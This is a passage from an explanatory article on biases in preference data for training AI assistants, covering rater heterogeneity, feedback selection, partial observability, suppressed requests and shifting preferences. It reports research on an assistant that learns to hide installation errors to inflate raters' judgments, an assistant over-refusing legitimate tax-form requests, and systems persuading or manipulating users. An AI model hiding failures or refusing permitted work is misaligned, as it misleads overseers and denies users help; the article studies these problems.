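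Both models were given each rater's aim, which a company usually does not know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also trained only small reward models, on text representations from one language model, Llama 3 8B, and did not train an assistant. They propose collecting better data by asking raters for their reasons, choosing the questions on which the model's predictions are least certain, and generating pairs of answers that differ in a single feature, but they did not test these proposals.

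Developers also need to know which choices came from the same person. Suppose that A wins 57% of anonymous comparisons. This could happen if everyone slightly prefers A, by 0.29 on the reward scale. It could also happen if 60% of people prefer A by 3 and 40% prefer B by 10, in which case B has the higher average reward, by 2.2. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when users differ in type, no number of anonymous comparisons is enough to learn which answer has the higher average reward. Asking each person several times would at least show whether the 57% comes from mild agreement or from a split.

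### Which comparisons and complaints get recorded

Inverse propensity weighting, which recommender researchers use for single items, also works for comparisons. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, start from the fact that a person can compare two products only after coming across both. They assume that the chance of a comparison is the product of two separate chances,

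π_AB = π_A × π_B

and weight each recorded comparison by 1/π_AB. If a person has an 80% chance of coming across each of two popular wines and a 10% chance of coming across an obscure one, a comparison between the popular wines gets a weight of 1.6, and a comparison between a popular wine and the obscure one gets 12.5.

They used the method on 311,089 purchases by 23,721 customers of an online wine seller in Taiwan to predict which new types of wine each customer would buy. Its top prediction was correct 4.1% of the time, compared with 3.0% for a list of the most popular wines. This does not show that the weighting helped, because the main comparison is with a list that ignores individual tastes, and they do not report results for the same model without weights.

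The data also fall short of what the theory requires. Chen, Fuh and Tsai count a customer who bought Bordeaux but never Marlborough as preferring Bordeaux, although the customer may never have seen a Marlborough. They treat a pair as observed only when the customer bought exactly one of the two, so someone who considered both wines and bought both counts as not having compared them. The estimated propensities therefore mix what customers came across with what they liked, which is the confusion the weights are meant to remove.

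Developers of assistants are in some ways better placed, because they know which two answers were on the screen and can calculate how likely the model was to generate each. Applying the correction to assistants is an extrapolation from the wine study and would require some changes. Any particular long answer is extremely unlikely to appear, so its weight would be enormous, and developers would have to group answers by features such as length or stance, as the wine study grouped bottles by region, grape and price. The product rule would also fail under negatively correlated sampling, where the presence of one answer lowers the chance of another. Weighting cannot recover answers that the model never gives.

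Outside paid rating sessions, most users give no feedback. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) explains that the few who do are unrepresentative because people click thumbs up or thumbs down when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. It cites one working system in which 34% of the feedback was favourable but 83% of responses were actually good. If both figures are right, users must have been about nine and a half times as likely to leave feedback on a bad response as on a good one.

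The paper builds on post-stratification, which estimates quality within each group of interactions and then averages the estimates, weighted by the groups' true sizes. Suppose that 90% of conversations are casual and 10% are about code, that users like 90% of the casual ones and 50% of the code ones, and that half of all feedback concerns code. The raw average is 70%, and the corrected average is 86%. If programmers start to leave feedback more often, the raw average will fall further without any conversation getting worse. Plain post-stratification cannot correct the bias that arises if unhappy programmers are more likely to leave feedback than happy ones.

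Developers can also use signals that require no effort from users, such as whether they copy an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) warns that a user may be satisfied with an answer and have no reason to copy it. People often copy a useful factual answer into a document but rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, even one they enjoy. A reward model that treated every uncopied answer as a failure would learn to give conversational answers low scores.

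### Raters who see only part of what happened

An assistant that searches the web or runs software does much of its work out of the rater's sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what RLHF teaches an assistant when the rater sees only part of what happened. They assume that the rater forms a belief about the unseen part from the visible part, and judges by the average value of what might have happened. Training then favours whatever looks best to the rater.

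The main example is an assistant that installs software and can switch off error messages. Suppose an installation works half the time, and a successful one is worth 6 to the user. A failure with an error message is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −4 because nobody knows there is anything to fix. Not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant did not try, so the rater gives the empty log an expected value of −0.8.

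| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 2.6 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.8 |

Feedback from this rater will teach the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for cases like this, where the assistant gets better ratings by making the rater overestimate its performance more. A rater who suspected a hidden failure more than half the time would rate the honest assistant higher.

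A rater who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. The assistant gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating its work. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step. They also proved that a policy that feedback wrongly selects over a better one must have at least one of these two problems, provided the same events always look the same to the rater.

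The rater's preferences are not wrong in either case, and they do not differ from the user's. A developer who knew what the rater believed could correct for it, but some ambiguity may remain even with unlimited comparisons. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off the error messages. If the rater thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, the developer can infer only their average value from the rater's choices. An average of 6 could mean that each is worth 6, or that success with the messages off is worth 12 and success with them on is worth nothing. A reward model that assigned 12 to success with the messages off would give the assistant an incentive to hide errors.

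Lang and colleagues tested a method that accounts for the rater's beliefs in four toy cases with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. The adjusted method found the best policy in three, although the theory had predicted ambiguity in one of those and they attributed that success to luck. They also proved that small mistakes about what the rater believes cause only small errors in the inferred values if no ambiguity remains. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a later theoretical paper, shows that a developer does not need an exact model of the rater's beliefs and can instead use one flexible enough to represent every possibility that fits the true beliefs.

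Another approach is to delay the rating until the rater knows more. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained language models to advise shoppers. One version learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the rater had also seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the screen the customer needed. The simulation does not depend on what the assistant promised, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. Another language model played the customer and rater during training, but the final test used 200 people.

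| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The customers wanted the same screen throughout, and their ratings fell from 3.74 to 2.65 when they found out they did not have it. In a log of ratings, that drop would look like a change in preference. The outcome was easy to show because the experiment gave each shopper one clear requirement. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for advice whose effects unfold over a long time.

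### Requests that users stop making

A company can also look at what people ask its assistant to do, but people may stop asking for things the assistant refuses or does badly. The argument below is an inference from research on shops and recommenders, not a finding about assistants.

Suppose 1,000 people want help with a tax form every month. The assistant helps 600 of them but refuses the other 400 because the way they describe their situation triggers a safety rule. Each month, half of the people it refuses stop asking.

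| Month | People who want help | Requests | Refusals | Requests the assistant meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 60% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 75% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 700 | 100 | 86% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 650 | 50 | 92% |
| Limit | 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 100% |

Requests for help with tax forms fall by 40% while the success rate climbs to 100%. The assistant has not got better at tax forms and people have not lost interest in them, but a product manager might read the figures that way. If the company then moves its engineers to more popular tasks, the drop in requests becomes permanent.

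The company has one advantage over a shop that sells out, which is that it logs the requests it refuses, while the shop has no record of the sales it missed. The first month's log contains the full demand of 1,000, but later logs contain less and less of it. The count can also be too high if people rephrase refused requests.

New users offer a partial check, because they have not yet learned from experience what the assistant refuses. If they ask about tax forms as often as new users did a year ago, the drop among longtime users probably comes from their experience with the assistant. But people also hear about an assistant's weaknesses from others, and newcomers may differ from earlier users.

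After the company fixes the assistant's handling of tax forms, it can tell a random half of the people who gave up that the assistant now handles them. If those people come back and the others do not, the demand was still there. Where the assistant was right to refuse, though, continued demand is not a reason to comply, because people may go on wanting instructions that an assistant should not give.

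### Judging by earlier or later preferences

Sometimes a person's preferences really have changed, and the assistant may have helped to change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which preferences an assistant should serve in that case. Carroll's earlier work measured how recommenders shift their users' tastes. The 2024 paper models a person as having a different reward function in each state of mind, and the AI's actions can move the person between states.

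In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he values each step of this at −100. After one step he has become a conspiracy theorist and values each further step at 100. If doing nothing is worth 0 to him throughout, these are the totals for ten steps of conspiracy theories:

| Preferences that judge each step | Total | What this standard can reward |
|---|---|---|
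| Bob's initial preferences | −1,000 | Holding people to the views they started with |
| Bob's preferences at the time | 800 | Accepting a short-term cost to create a taste that is easy to satisfy |
| Bob's final preferences | 1,000 | Any influence that people end up endorsing |

Initial preferences look safest here only because Bob started out sceptical. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, a system that followed his initial preferences would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and would draw him back if he began to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Relearning his preferences every year would not necessarily help, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

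Serving people's initial preferences can even lead an AI system to change them as people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him to become and remain a poet, while he grows steadily more miserable by his later standards.

Carroll and colleagues argue that RLHF for language models most resembles judging by final preferences, because raters choose after reading answers that may already have persuaded or flattered them. Since raters often judge one answer at a time, it also resembles looking only one step ahead. That limits prolonged persuasion but not quick tricks such as clickbait, which is rewarded immediately but later loses the user's trust.

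They compare eight standards and find a serious flaw in each. One standard, which they propose themselves, allows an AI system to influence a person only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI system, under every set of preferences they could come to have. This rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But when those sets of preferences disagree strongly, it also rules out nearly everything else, and in Bob's case it permits only doing nothing.

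We cannot tell from the mathematics which changes are good. The figures for Bob would fit just as well if he dreaded a language course and came to love it. The model also covers more than preferences in the strict sense, since a state of mind includes beliefs and emotions. By its definition, the shoppers who found out about their televisions had a new reward function, although they still wanted the same things in a television. An assistant that gives people accurate information will therefore often count as influencing them.

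Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that asking people what they want influences what they want. They cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds were the same. Other studies found that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their first preference was weak. A rater who starts with no preference between two answers may therefore form one by choosing. Kanwal and Tran propose that developers should aim to govern how preferences develop over time and favour changes that people endorse on reflection, but someone would still have to decide what counts as reflection.

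### Two opposite errors

An analyst who sees a change in behaviour can mistake a limit on someone's options for a preference, as Freedman and colleagues' robot did when it inferred that a person with no better route liked lava. The analyst can also dismiss a real change of mind as bad data. Correcting for the first error makes the second more likely, because missing options could explain nearly any change in choices.

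Suppose a woman learning to program used to ask an assistant to explain its code and now asks only for the code. She may have given up on the explanations because they were confusing, or she may have learned enough not to need them. If the assistant drops explanations in the first case, she will never see that a newer version explains things well, and her later requests will not correct the mistake. If it keeps explaining in the second case, she will be annoyed and can tell it to stop.

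Suppose that wrongly stopping explanations is a mistake that lasts 50 weeks, wrongly continuing them is one that lasts two, and a week of either is equally bad. The assistant should then stop only if the chance that the user's preference has really changed is above 50/52, or about 96%. Occasionally offering a short explanation that she can ignore is better than either stopping completely or continuing as before, since her reaction will show whether her preference has changed.

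The balance is different when a user withdraws permission. If a user who let an assistant read her email tells it to stop, it should stop at once, whether she has changed her mind about privacy or is only having a bad day. Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case, in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The options have not changed and she knows what they are, so a record of what was available can't show whether her preference has changed. The assistant overrules her if it treats the new request as a lapse, but ignores the instruction she gave for exactly this situation if it treats the request as a change of mind.

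Quality control can also dismiss real changes in preference. A company that discards raters who contradict their earlier answers will remove both careless raters and anyone who has reconsidered. Keswani and colleagues found that repeated choices alone could not distinguish tiredness from reflection. The mistake can perpetuate itself, because raters in the remaining data will rarely appear to change their minds.

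### What developers can do

Preference data should record what was on offer. The record of each comparison should include both answers, the model version, who the rater was and what they could see. Usage logs should also include refusals, failed attempts and the tools the assistant had that day. The case for this comes from shops and recommender systems, where records of what was in stock or on display made corrections possible. Fuller logs do not by themselves change how an assistant behaves.

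Developers can let raters reject both answers by choosing "neither". *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* provides a reward model for language models' answers that uses these rejections. The option helps when both answers are bad and the rater notices that they are.

One proposal is to vary the candidate responses. Of the proposals that concern the choice set, this one has the most direct support from language models, which comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Experiments by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar provide similar evidence for reward models. The drawback in a public product is that some users will get answers that the developers expect to be worse.

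Showing raters the outcome had a large effect in simple shopping decisions when Liang and colleagues tested it with language models and with people.

A reward model could allow for several choice sets by assigning probabilities to what a person noticed or thought possible, as in the calculation about the peanut shopper. Lang and colleagues' adjustment for raters' beliefs is similar, but they tried it only on toy problems. Developers might estimate the probabilities from eye-tracking, from the time spent on each answer or by asking raters what they checked.

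**Asking a follow-up question**, such as "Did you stop asking because you no longer need this, or because it did not work?", can provide the reason that a usage log leaves out. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly propose collecting raters' reasons. In related work, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared revised answers that a model wrote with and without a user's comments. Revisions written with the comments were significantly more likely to fix the problem. But language models acting as judges often failed to recognise the corrected answer and preferred a worse one.

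That last result matters to developers who use AI judges in place of people. The judge lacked the user's information about what was wrong, much like Lang and colleagues' rater with an empty log. A developer who relied on its verdicts would conclude that user feedback is mostly noise, and might stop collecting it.
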